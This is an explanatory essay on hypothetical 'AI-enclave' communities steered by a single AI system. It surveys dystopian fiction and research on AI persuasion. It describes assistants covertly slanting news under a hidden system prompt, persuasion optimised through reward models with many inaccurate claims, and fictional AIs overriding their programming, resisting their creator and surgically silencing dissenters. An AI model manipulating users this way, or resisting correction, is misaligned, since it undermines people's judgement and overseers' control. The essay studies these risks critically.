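# AI-enclave societies: how a single AI system could control what people believe, want and feel

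## What an AI-enclave society is

An AI-enclave society is a community whose members get their information, entertainment, advice and much of their company through a single AI system. Whoever controls that system could gain unusual influence over what the members believe, want and feel. No such society exists today. The idea comes from fiction and from research on AI risks, though some of its elements already exist in schools, public services and laboratory experiments.

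In a hypothetical valley settlement of four thousand people, the council has given every household the same AI assistant. When Ruth, a resident, wakes up, the assistant reads her a news story about layoffs in the nearest city and skips one about a trade school opening there. Over breakfast she asks it for winter boots for her nine-year-old son, and it offers three pairs, all from suppliers on the council's list. Her son spends the morning with the assistant on a history lesson about the hard winter when the founders left the city. At night, once he is asleep, Ruth tells it that she misses her sister, who moved away two years ago. The assistant is good at these conversations. It has a record of the sister's name and of the quarrel before she left, and it lets Ruth talk for an hour. Then it says that her sister had seemed unhappy for a long time, and that people who leave are often unhappy.

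Ruth may not have been told any lies that day, and most of what she heard was useful. But the news, the lesson and the consolation are all slanted against the city, and she has no other source to check them against. Her neighbours can't help much, because they heard the same news. In an ordinary town, a newspaper, a shopkeeper, a teacher and a friend might each mislead her, but they would have to conspire to mislead her in the same direction.

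### The definition and the five conditions

"AI enclave" has no fixed technical meaning. To programmers, an enclave is usually a sealed compartment inside a computer. *Nitro Enclaves concepts*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a virtual machine with no connection to any outside network. Grey and Segerie (2025) use the word in a sense closer to this report's in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter. They write that in a world full of persuasive AI, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which systems they deal with most, and people who no longer know whom to trust could retreat into "ideological enclaves", afraid that anything from outside is a sophisticated lie.

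The meaning here is narrower. An AI enclave is a community whose members' information, consumption and advice pass mainly through one AI system that someone, or the system itself, can steer. The operator is whoever can set what the system says and shows: a company, a state, the community's leaders, or the AI system, if it pursues ends that nobody gave it. "Mainly" leaves room for the odd book or visiting cousin. "One" is stricter, and it rules out some arrangements that look similar at first. South Korea is about to offer free AI services to everyone in the country under the brand "AI for all". According to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026), though, the services come from separate teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, so a citizen who distrusts one can ask another. (If a ministry dictated the answers of all three, they would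 count as one system for this purpose.)

For an enclave to be dangerous in the way people fear, five things have to hold together:

1. The system can change what people believe, want or feel. There is some evidence for this already. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, and found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could shift both beliefs and behaviour on questions of public policy, finance and health.
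2. It has the occasions to do so. An assistant that people consult once a month has few. The Korean agents will have many more: as Nam (2026), in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*, reports, they will take reservations, payments and other requests by messenger, phone call and text message.
3. Members cannot check what it tells them. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, argue that some influence is hidden in the way developers build AI systems, before any user types a word. A member who can't see that process needs some other source to compare answers with.
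4. Something keeps outside influences away. It might be a filter, a language barrier, distance, distrust of strangers or plain lack of interest.
5. The arrangement lasts long enough for its effects to build up, and perhaps for children to grow up knowing nothing else.

The case is weaker if any one of these conditions fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five had a four-in-five chance of holding in some community and that they were independent. The chance of all five holding would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Independence is doubtful, though. A system that is good at changing minds could use the same skill to discourage members from seeking second opinions or leaving, so success on the first condition would make the other four more likely and the true figure would be higher. Some danger could also remain if a condition failed, since an enclave that lasted only one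 summer could still empty its members' savings accounts.

### Three routes to an enclave

Members might found an AI-enclave society on purpose, to protect a way of life. A congregation could ask an AI system for school lessons, novels and filters that will keep its children in the faith, and get good ones cheaply. The founders know what they are choosing and why, but their children have no choice. A society founded this way is closed to outside influence from the start, and the AI system may hardly need to persuade anyone, since the first generation already agrees with it.

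A ruler or a company might instead impose one system on a population. El Salvador shows that a president and a company can decide which system teaches a generation, and that they can have a good reason for doing so. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced with the Salvadoran government that it would put its model Grok into more than 5,000 public schools over two years, reaching over a million students (xAI, 2025). By September 2026 President Nayib Bukele was reporting AI tutors in more than 1,000 schools and promising them to every public school within 18 months. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) adds that 171 pilot schools scored near the German and Swedish averages on an international test, and that the World Bank warned against treating those scores as representative of the whole school system. The country is nowhere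 near an enclave, because the programme combines the tutors with ordinary classes, and pupils go home to parents, friends and television.

The third route is drift, in which nobody sets out to create an enclave. Grey and Segerie describe people handing over navigation, then memory, then financial and personal decisions, with each step sensible on its own. As people's skills fade, going back gets harder. If most of a population drifted towards the same product, its maker would end up operating an enclave. Isolation is weakest on this route, because only habit and the trouble of moving years of personal history to a new system keep people from trying a competitor.

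### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Suppose the council would rather Ruth didn't visit her sister. The assistant could tell her that the bus fare has doubled and that snow will probably close the road by Sunday. That is persuasion, because it gives her reasons, true or false, to weigh. Or it could wait until she is tired and lonely, bring up the quarrel, and let her conclude that the visit would go badly, without telling her that the council wants her at home. That is manipulation, influence that gets around her judgement, often by staying hidden. Or the assistant could tell her that any household with a member in the city loses its shop credit for a month, which is coercion.

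These distinctions follow the definitions in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), where persuasion openly appeals to a person's capacity to deliberate, manipulation covertly undermines that capacity, and coercion restricts the acceptable alternatives. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which deals with AI agents influencing one another, distinguishes an agent that has been persuaded to prefer the requested action from one that has been coerced by a threatened penalty. Ruth would rather stay at home if she had been persuaded, but would still rather go if she had been coerced. Manipulation also leaves her wanting to stay, so it is hard to tell from persuasion without knowing how she came to want that. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) considers manipulation most dangerous when its targets don't fully realise how or why someone is shaping their judgement.

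Researchers do not all cut the field in the same places. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, call the rest "rational persuasion", and put deliberate deception under manipulation. The disagreement matters more in an enclave than elsewhere. A false claim about the road leaves Ruth's judgement intact if she can ring the bus company. If her only way of asking is the assistant, the false claim gets around her judgement about as well as a trick would. (What exactly makes manipulation wrong is a separate question, and a disputed one.)

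In the same studies, how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. An inspector who counted these cues in Ruth's chat logs would learn something about how the system treats her, but little about how much it has changed her mind.

### Filter bubbles and surveillance states

A filter bubble is the narrowed view of the world that people get when software picks content to suit their past tastes. In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu imagine an extreme case, in which a fan of an American college football team reads articles and hears podcasts that an AI system generated for that fan alone. Eventually the fan's picture of the sport no longer matches anyone else's, even that of other fans of the same team. Bergstrom and Ogbunu worry that a society of such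 people has no shared understanding left with which to make decisions.

Members of an enclave, by contrast, share a great deal, and one operator supplies most of it. This makes their errors harder to notice. The lone fan's odd beliefs are challenged in the first conversation at a bar, but Ruth's survive a conversation with her neighbour and probably grow stronger, because the neighbour seems to be an independent witness but relies on the same operator. An enclave also covers more of life than a feed does, including shopping, schooling and comfort.

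The operator of an AI enclave would shape people's beliefs directly and might not need to punish anyone. A surveillance state controls conduct, mainly by watching people and punishing them, so a frightened citizen can obey and still privately disbelieve everything it says. The two methods combine easily, because an AI assistant that people confide in would be well placed to inform on them.

### How developers make and steer a language model

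All of this depends on how easily an operator can set what the system says. The assistant in the valley would run on a language model, a program that learns patterns from text and uses them to produce new text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect and filter a huge amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet, and run it through a network of simple connected units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, which engineers call weights. After weeks or months of training on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the weights encode broad knowledge of language and the world. The result, called a base model, has not been specifically trained in how to treat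 users.

Post-training shapes how the model behaves. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, or have people rate its answers and then adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The model's tone and manners come largely from this stage, and bias can too. If the raters prefer favorable answers about the valley, the model will tend to produce them.

The finished product adds more software around the model, such as web access and filters that block certain inputs or outputs. It usually has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. Ruth's council might use one to instruct the assistant to favour news that reflects well on the settlement and not to reveal these instructions.

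These methods differ greatly in how much money and time they take. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a settlement of four thousand people will not build one. The council could download a model with published weights and post-train it a little for far less. Writing a system prompt takes only an afternoon, and it can still change the model's behavior a good deal. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in two versions of their experiment and varied the system prompt. They told the model to use specific manipulative cues in one version, while in the other they gave no such direction and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

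Because steering a model takes little effort, an enclave can have more than one operator, at different levels. The council writes the prompt, but the company that trained the model has already shaped how it responds to prompts, and the council may know little more about that than Ruth does.

### How to read the size of an effect

To measure influence, the Gemini studies had participants mark their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chat with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of information cards, and then mark the scale again. If, to use made-up numbers, the chat group moved on average from 50 to 58 and the card group from 50 to 53, the effect of chatting rather than reading would be the difference between the two movements, 5 points. The studies' cards favoured one side, as the model did, so the studies measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The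 effect would probably look larger if the comparison group had read nothing.

Researchers often report such a shift in "percentage points", a term they also use for shares of people. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 45% of a group, it has risen by 5 percentage points, or 12.5% of its starting level. An average shift of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

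A study of mood on a seven-step scale can't be set beside a study of belief on a hundred-point one without some conversion, and the usual one is to divide by the standard deviation, the typical spread of answers in the group:

effect = (average change in the treated group − average change in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. Nobody would notice this difference in one person, but across many people it could decide a close vote. A shift of one full standard deviation would move the same person to about the 84th percentile.

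Converting points to standard deviations can make influence look stronger in close-knit communities, because the spread is small where people already agree. With a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points become 0.5 standard deviations, and the influence looks two and a half times as strong although nobody has moved any further. Neither unit measures how long a shift lasts. A shift that researchers measure minutes after one chat may be gone in a week, or daily use of the assistant may renew it before it fades, and a single session can't show which will happen.

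## Machine-run societies in fiction and imagined futures

Nobody has watched a community live under one AI system for a generation, but writers have been imagining it since at least 1909, first in fiction and more recently in forecasts and thought experiments. Each work has to decide what the machine controls and how, who controls the machine, whether anyone can leave, and what goes wrong. An enclave would raise the same questions, although the imagined machines have little in common with a language model and many rely on drugs, surgery or sealed rooms.

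The usual model for a society whose people are controlled but content is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which the rulers are human. Ten World Controllers keep the peace by breeding people for their jobs, playing them slogans in their sleep and handing out a pleasant drug called soma, so hardly anyone wants to rebel. If a machine did the Controllers' work, the changes to such a society would depend a good deal on who, if anyone, directed the machine.

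### A machine that nobody understands

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, each alone in a room, and the Machine brings them food, air, music and their friends' voices. When Vashti, who gives lectures, travels to see her son Kuno, his room is exactly like hers, down to the temperature and the buttons. At home she would prefer a smaller bed, but beds are the same size all over the world, and a second size would require vast alterations in the Machine. The only book she owns, which she keeps beside the bed, is a manual with instructions for every contingency.

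The Machine rules these people mostly by supplying everything they need. They also come to know less. Fashionable lecturers grow to distrust direct observation, and one advises taking ideas second-hand, or better still tenth-hand. A Central Committee makes announcements, but nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole, so nobody Vashti could ask about the bed is able to do anything about it.

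In Forster's story, Kuno gets out through an old shaft and lands in a hollow, where he can breathe only because air from below has pooled there. The outside air hurts him whenever he tries to climb the sides. The Machine's repair equipment drags him back. No machine prompts Vashti's reaction. She weeps for her son, but she is also disgusted, and ashamed of having borne him. Later the authorities abolish the respirators that people need for visits to the surface, and most people accept the change.

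The Machine breaks down slowly. The music develops odd noises and the bathwater starts to smell, and people complain, then get used to it. By the time the repair system itself needs repair, no one knows how to fix it. The whole underground population dies, leaving a few people on the surface to start again. Editor Eric's review *The Machine Stops* notes that Forster explains neither how this society came about nor why the Machine breaks down. That leaves a gap for anyone interested in drift, the unplanned route into an enclave, because the story begins after the drift is over.

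### Protection without a limit

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947) shows machines taking over through commerce. A shop opens in the small town of Two Rivers, selling black robots called humanoids. The humanoids offer every household a free trial, and full service to anyone who signs over all their property. Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, refuses to sign. Within days he finds humanoids working at the drugstore and the bank's windows, and directing traffic. When the bank forces him into bankruptcy, the judges and lawyers have humanoid assistants too, so no independent institution is left to hear his objections.

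The humanoids act without malice, following one rule, the Prime Directive: "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, William Stoddard reads the story as a reply to Isaac Asimov, who wrote stories for the same magazine about robots that may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Williamson asks what happens if a machine takes such a rule entirely seriously. Underhill's wife, Aurora, is delighted at first. Then the humanoids stop her from cooking (hot stoves), doing needlework (needles) and driving, and they remove her novels because the characters are unhappy and in danger. Her daughter gives up the violin after realising she will never play as well as her new teachers. Her son runs away, and a humanoid brings him back.

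One central brain on a distant planet controls all the humanoids. Its inventor, an old man named Sledge, had seen people wreck that planet in a war, so he built the brain to resist human meddling. When he later tried to soften the directive, the brain resisted him too. He still has a personal exemption from the humanoids' care, though it ranks below the directive. With Underhill's help, he builds a weapon to destroy the brain from far away. The humanoids know about it all along and let him finish because they can use the device as a source of power. Then they operate on him. Afterwards they tell Underhill that Sledge had a brain tumour, which made him hallucinate that he had invented the humanoids. Sledge now thinks they are wonderful. Underhill, terrified, tells them that he is perfectly happy too and won't need an operation.

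This order never breaks down. Everyone in it reports being happy, and a survey of Two Rivers would find the policy a great success.

Deni Ellis Béchard's novel *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine* (2025) takes a similar rule further. Béchard's essay about the book, *What If Instead of Making Paperclips...*, explains the reasoning. A powerful AI that has to protect people will keep facing cases in which it can save some only by sacrificing others, such as a driverless car that must hit either one pedestrian or a crowd. It could avoid these choices by removing the situations in which people can be hurt. Since people are the greatest danger to one another, it would have to separate them permanently.

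In Béchard's novel *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*, the machine isolates all seven billion people left on Earth and, according to NewSouth Books' summary, gives them vivid imagined worlds in which every desire comes true. It resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies any experience a person wants. When Béchard described the idea to a friend, the friend asked where to sign up. The machine has overridden its own programming to do this, so it is its own operator. One character has lived in its care since infancy. The novel goes further than an enclave in one respect, because people supplied by the same machine no longer share a world. Ruth, the resident of the imagined valley, could at least discuss the news with a neighbour, even if the neighbour had heard the same news.

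### Rulers behind the computer

In Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970), people believe that a computer governs them. UniComp, buried under the Swiss Alps, decides each person's job, home continent and spouse, and whether they may have children. Everybody wears a bracelet, which scanners read to indicate where the wearer may go. Everybody also gets a monthly drug treatment that keeps them calm and cooperative. Each week they see an adviser and report their own lapses and other people's.

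Much of the control in the novel comes from drugs and from the belief that they are medicine. Veena Das, in *Science and violence in popular fiction*, identifies a medical model of health as the means of control. If obedience is health, a person with doubts must be ill, and reporting a doubting friend is a kindness. In a passage that Mises Wire reprints, the hero, Chip, scolds himself for wanting a say in treatment: "As if consent had anything to do with a treatment". He begins to think for himself again when other doubters show him how to get his doses reduced.

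Chip and a woman named Lilac then discover that museum maps show islands missing from current ones. The old maps give them a second source to check the current ones against, which Ruth lacks. Years later the two escape to one of the islands, but this is also part of the plan, because the system steers its misfits there to keep them away from everyone else. The perfect society puts even rebellion to use, as Das says. The boldest islanders come back to attack UniComp, and the people who run it invite those who get close to join them.

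The book's surprise is that people run UniComp. According to Mal Warwick on Books, a review site, the computer makes no decisions of its own, though the public thinks it does. A small community of "programmers" lives in luxury beneath it, led by a founder named Wei whom everybody else believes dead. Near the end, Wei admits that there is joy in controlling people. Chip shoots him and blows up the computer. In an AI enclave, a machine could similarly disguise who rules. People who resent a ruler's order may accept the same order from a machine that seems to have no interests of its own, and Ruth could spend years trusting or distrusting her assistant without thinking about the council.

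### Forecasts and contest worlds

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve ways that life with advanced AI might turn out. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises one of them, the "benevolent dictator", as a society in which everybody knows that an AI is in charge and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. Tegmark's AI divides the planet into sectors, including one each for art, the pursuit of knowledge and pleasure, and several for religions. Each sector has local rules on top of the universal ones. Everyone wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch and punish them. People may move to another sector whenever they like, and every child learns that the other sectors exist.

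A strict religious sector could look very much like an enclave from the inside. The right to leave, and schooling that teaches children about that right, make a large difference, but both depend on the AI continuing to honour them. People have comfort and variety, but they cannot leave the system as a whole or vote it out, and they have no real say in humanity's future.

*Life 3.0* also opens with a short story in which a secretive team uses an AI called Prometheus to make films and news. Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018) includes an extract about a campaign against nuclear war. Blockbusters show a war starting by accident, documentaries explain what nuclear winter would do to each country, and soon people are discussing the danger everywhere. Commentators notice a concerted push. Of all these works, this comes closest to what an AI system could do with today's methods. The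 campaign uses no drugs or walls, its cause is good, and a viewer would have no reason to object to any single film.

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, ran a contest for imagined worlds set in 2045. In "Hall of Mirrors", which came third, people live in separate media bubbles, disagree about what is real and can't tell whether a stranger is human or artificial. An episode of the institute's podcast about the entries, *Imagine A World* (2023), adds that medicine and therapy have improved and that the bubbles help sustain the people in them. No one is clearly in charge. The old institutions survive only in appearance, and life is fairly calm although the society is deeply unstable.

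"Core Central" came second. Seven academics wrote it, and the Future of Life Institute reports that they settled on a single central AI system to govern the entire world, which eventually moves beyond nation states. Governing people is different from supplying their news and company, so Core Central need not be an enclave. It would become the largest one possible if the same system took over those jobs, and a dissatisfied citizen would have no other country to move to. (Buck Shlegeris and Ozzie Gooen, who write about AI risk, have imagined closed communities on a smaller scale.)

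| Work | What the machine controls | Means | Who controls the machine | Can anyone leave? | How the order fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forster, 1909 | Food, air, contact with others | Comfort, and fear of the surface | Nobody understands the whole | Barely | It breaks and no one can mend it |
| Williamson, 1947 | Work, property, pastimes | Free service, then surgery | A fixed directive | No | It lasts, and people lose all purpose |
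| *This Perfect Day*, 1970 | Jobs, marriage, births, travel | Monthly drugs, advisers | Hidden programmers | Only to islands the system has chosen | A rebel blows up the computer |
| Béchard, 2025 | Each person's whole surroundings | Isolation and granted wishes | The machine itself | No | It keeps people safe by taking away one another's company |
| Benevolent dictator, 2017 | Law and security everywhere | Surveillance, with a choice of sectors | The AI | Between sectors only | People lose their say over the future |
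| Hall of Mirrors, 2022 | News, and who seems human | Separate media bubbles | No single operator | No wall, but little common ground outside | People can't agree on what is real |
| Core Central, 2022 | World government | Central decisions | The AI | No other state exists | Contest rules required a hopeful world |

### What the stories foresaw and what their plots needed

The most plausible prediction in these works is that a controlling system would start by making people's lives more comfortable. Aurora lets the humanoid stay because it has cleaned the house, cooked dinner and done her hair, and Underhill gives in when she starts to cry. South Korea's free AI agents and El Salvador's classroom tutors also offer people something useful at no charge. That doesn't make them a means of control, but it does suggest that if such a service ever became one, few people would resist early on, when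 resisting would be easiest.

Forster and Williamson both foresaw that people would lose skills, but for different reasons. In Forster's world, people gradually stop understanding the whole Machine because nobody needs to. In Williamson's story, Aurora's daughter gives up the violin, despite excellent lessons, because she sees no point in continuing. An AI enclave could cause either kind of loss, though its people would probably be less dependent than Forster's, who suffocate when the Machine stops. If a valley's AI assistant went down for a week, residents would have to read books and ask one another for advice.

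Other features serve the plots. Drugs, surgery and conditioning make control nearly certain, and readers see at once that something is wrong. A language model can influence people only through words, pictures and the choice of what to show them. The experiments on Google's Gemini model found shifts in average belief and behaviour, a much weaker effect than a fictional operation that turns an assassin into an admirer.

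A single machine is also convenient for a novelist because a character can destroy it, as Chip does with explosives and some luck. By contrast, a language model's weights are a file, so an operator with a copy could have the assistant running again in another building, perhaps within hours. Changing Ruth's assistant wouldn't require explosives, since a new council could rewrite the system prompt, but it would be hard to get people to want a new council.

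The novelists also need a character on whom the control fails, because otherwise no one would notice it and there would be little story. Sledge has his exemption, and Levin's Chip shields his arm from the injector. Real resistance is likely to be a matter of degree. Some of Ruth's neighbours would believe nearly everything the assistant told them, others would believe half, and a few would argue with it for fun. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the doubters would find one another than whether one of them is immune.

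Readers know that Sledge had no tumour because they have heard his story and seen his weapon, but members of an enclave would not have that help. A visitor who first met him in hospital would see a cheerful old man with a bandaged head and hear a plausible medical explanation.

### What a story can and cannot show

Adding vivid detail to an imagined future makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true exactly as told. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* required a timeline with at least two events for each year, though according to its rules "worldbuilding is not prediction". Entrants were at a disadvantage if they filled fewer than 23 years, and a 23-year timeline had at least 46 events. Even if each of 46 events had a generous 90% chance of happening, and they were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be 0.9 to the 46th power, or about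 0.8%. Events in a good timeline support one another, so the true figure would be higher, but a coherent world can still be very improbable.

Counting stories is little help in judging how likely a future is, because writers and organisers choose them for other reasons. The Future of Life Institute's contest required worlds that were not dystopian, since the Institute considered media depictions of the future overwhelmingly dystopian already. Novelists have the opposite incentive, and they rarely write about towns where people try an AI assistant and soon lose interest in it.

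The works also aren't independent of one another. Williamson was answering Asimov. In notes on the podcast, *FLI podcast series Imagine a World*, a contest entrant lists novels by Ada Palmer and Ursula Le Guin among the inspirations for their team's entry. If ten imagined futures agree that comfort is the danger, some of that agreement comes from shared reading.

A story may also be a better record of its author's life than a forecast of other people's. Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" just after the atomic bombings, when he was thinking about well-meant inventions. Many years later he traced its emotional force to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so afraid of the surroundings that she kept him in a crib too long. At the request of the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, he reworked the story as a novel in which people develop psychic powers to use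 against the humanoids. The novel changed the humans' odds even though nobody had learned anything new about robots.

In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Michael Bess (2020) tells a story about a superintelligent android that merges peacefully with the living world, then calls the story "just one possible plot line". He writes that the android could just as easily turn out malicious or actively kind, or ignore humans as humans ignore the bacteria in their gut.

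Fiction can still refute a claim that something always holds, because one possible counterexample is enough, and it need not be likely. For example, someone might claim that an AI system which sincerely protects people can't oppress them. Williamson describes a system that does both, so the claim has to be given up or qualified, even though rhodomagnetic robots are not going to be built. Levin gives a similar counterexample to the idea that a community is free if people manage to leave it.

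Stories also reveal what people want. The Future of Life Institute hoped that its entries would help show which worlds are more or less desirable. The friend who asked Béchard where to sign up provided a small piece of evidence about what one person wanted, though it doesn't help predict what will happen. Das argues more broadly that popular fiction now serves some of the purposes of fairy tales by expressing fears that a society's official ideas suppress.

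A story can also suggest what to measure. Aurora's daughter gave up the violin when a better player moved into the house. Researchers could test whether real children do the same by giving some an AI tutor that plays flawlessly and others one that makes mistakes, then counting how many in each group still practise a year later.

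## How well AI changes beliefs through conversation

Unlike Williamson's humanoids, which can operate on anyone who objects to them, a language model can influence people only through words. In studies where people are paid to talk with a leading model for about ten minutes, their opinions on a political issue move by an average of roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and most of that change fades within months. Opinions hardly move when a model adds only an occasional persuasive sentence during ordinary use. Ruth's assistant falls somewhere between these two situations, because it talks to her all day and the council picks many of the subjects.

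### How a persuasion experiment works

Persuasion experiments usually have participants rate their opinion before and after a chat, as the Gemini studies did. A computer splits the participants randomly into two groups. One group might chat with a model instructed to argue for a road toll, while the other chats with a model about something harmless, such as autumn. Because the split is random, the groups should differ on average only in the conversation they had, so the gap between their second ratings is the effect of the persuasion.

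An experiment like this measures the effect of a persuasive conversation once someone is having one. The researchers arrange the conversation, choose its subject and pay participants to stay. Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want, but that does not explain well why researchers can still detect shifts months later.

### What makes a model persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has led three of the main studies. In the largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. They could leave after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven, which took nine minutes.

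The team tested many factors that might change a model's effect on beliefs. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were similar in size but post-trained differently were 3.5 points apart. Telling the model about the person it was talking to, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

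GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message, and the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for either interaction or tailoring over a generic message, but its studies were smaller and could more easily miss a gain of three points.

The researchers also trained some models specifically to persuade. Training them to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no measurable difference. Adding a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion, worked better. At each turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point shift in opinion that openly available models produced without it. With the reward model, a version of Meta's Llama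 small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

That result matters for a settlement that can't afford to build a leading model. The council could run the small one, but it would also need a reward model. The researchers trained theirs on 56,283 conversations with known effects on opinion. Four thousand residents would produce that many in about 14 conversations each, if the assistant asked for their opinions before and after each one.

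The researchers also tested eight persuasion strategies by writing them into the models' instructions. The most effective was to focus on facts and evidence. Models with that instruction moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and so did deep canvassing, a technique that relies on patient listening and shared experience.

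To see why, the team counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. They included statements like "The bus fare rose by 8% last year" but not opinions like "people deserve better buses". Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among the models that companies had post-trained themselves.

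The extra claims were less reliable. Across the study, 81% of all claims were accurate, but for the more persuasive GPT-4o the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that combining every technique that worked would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who started out opposed, with 30% of the claims inaccurate.

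The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling a large Llama model to make things up led it to make more inaccurate claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. An operator could therefore persuade people effectively with only true statements if it chose which ones they heard, as with Ruth's morning news about layoffs, which was presumably accurate.

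### Voters in three countries

Most people have made up their minds about a presidential candidate, even if they have weak views on a road toll. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested models on voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each model argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* (2025), the models were told to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the other person's views.

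In a study of 2,306 Americans, likely Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris model for about six minutes moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, estimate that this was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the two previous elections. Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump model moved less, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

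The shifts were larger in the other two countries, Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. Scientific American reports samples of about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. David Rand, a senior member of the team, says in The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in both countries changed how they would vote if the election were that day.

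Factual claims again persuaded people more than talk of a candidate's character, and again some of the claims were false. Nature Asia (2025) reports that in all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to the truth. Unlike Ruth, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which probably put some of them on guard.

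### AI against canvassers and champion debaters

An effect of 10 points is easier to interpret when compared with what a skilled person could achieve in the same kind of chat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back the top performers. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters picked the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time, and the best persuader in each of these groups won £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

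| Human persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They learned to write longer messages and make more claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human was clearly more persuasive than the AI was on average.

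The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation instead of 37. People rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and these ratings fell by nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well they felt understood.

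This is better evidence for the role of facts than the *Science* counts, because the researchers imposed the limits themselves. It still isn't proof, because cutting a message from 294 words to about 50 removes examples and explanations along with the claims, and a minute and a half of waiting gives the reader time to think of objections. False claims were also no less persuasive than true ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

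Ruth's assistant reads her the news aloud. Saying 294 words takes about two minutes, so the assistant would probably lose part of its advantage by speaking instead of writing, though nobody has run this contest by voice.

### From opinions to actions

An operator may care more about what members do than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To count as having signed, a person had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

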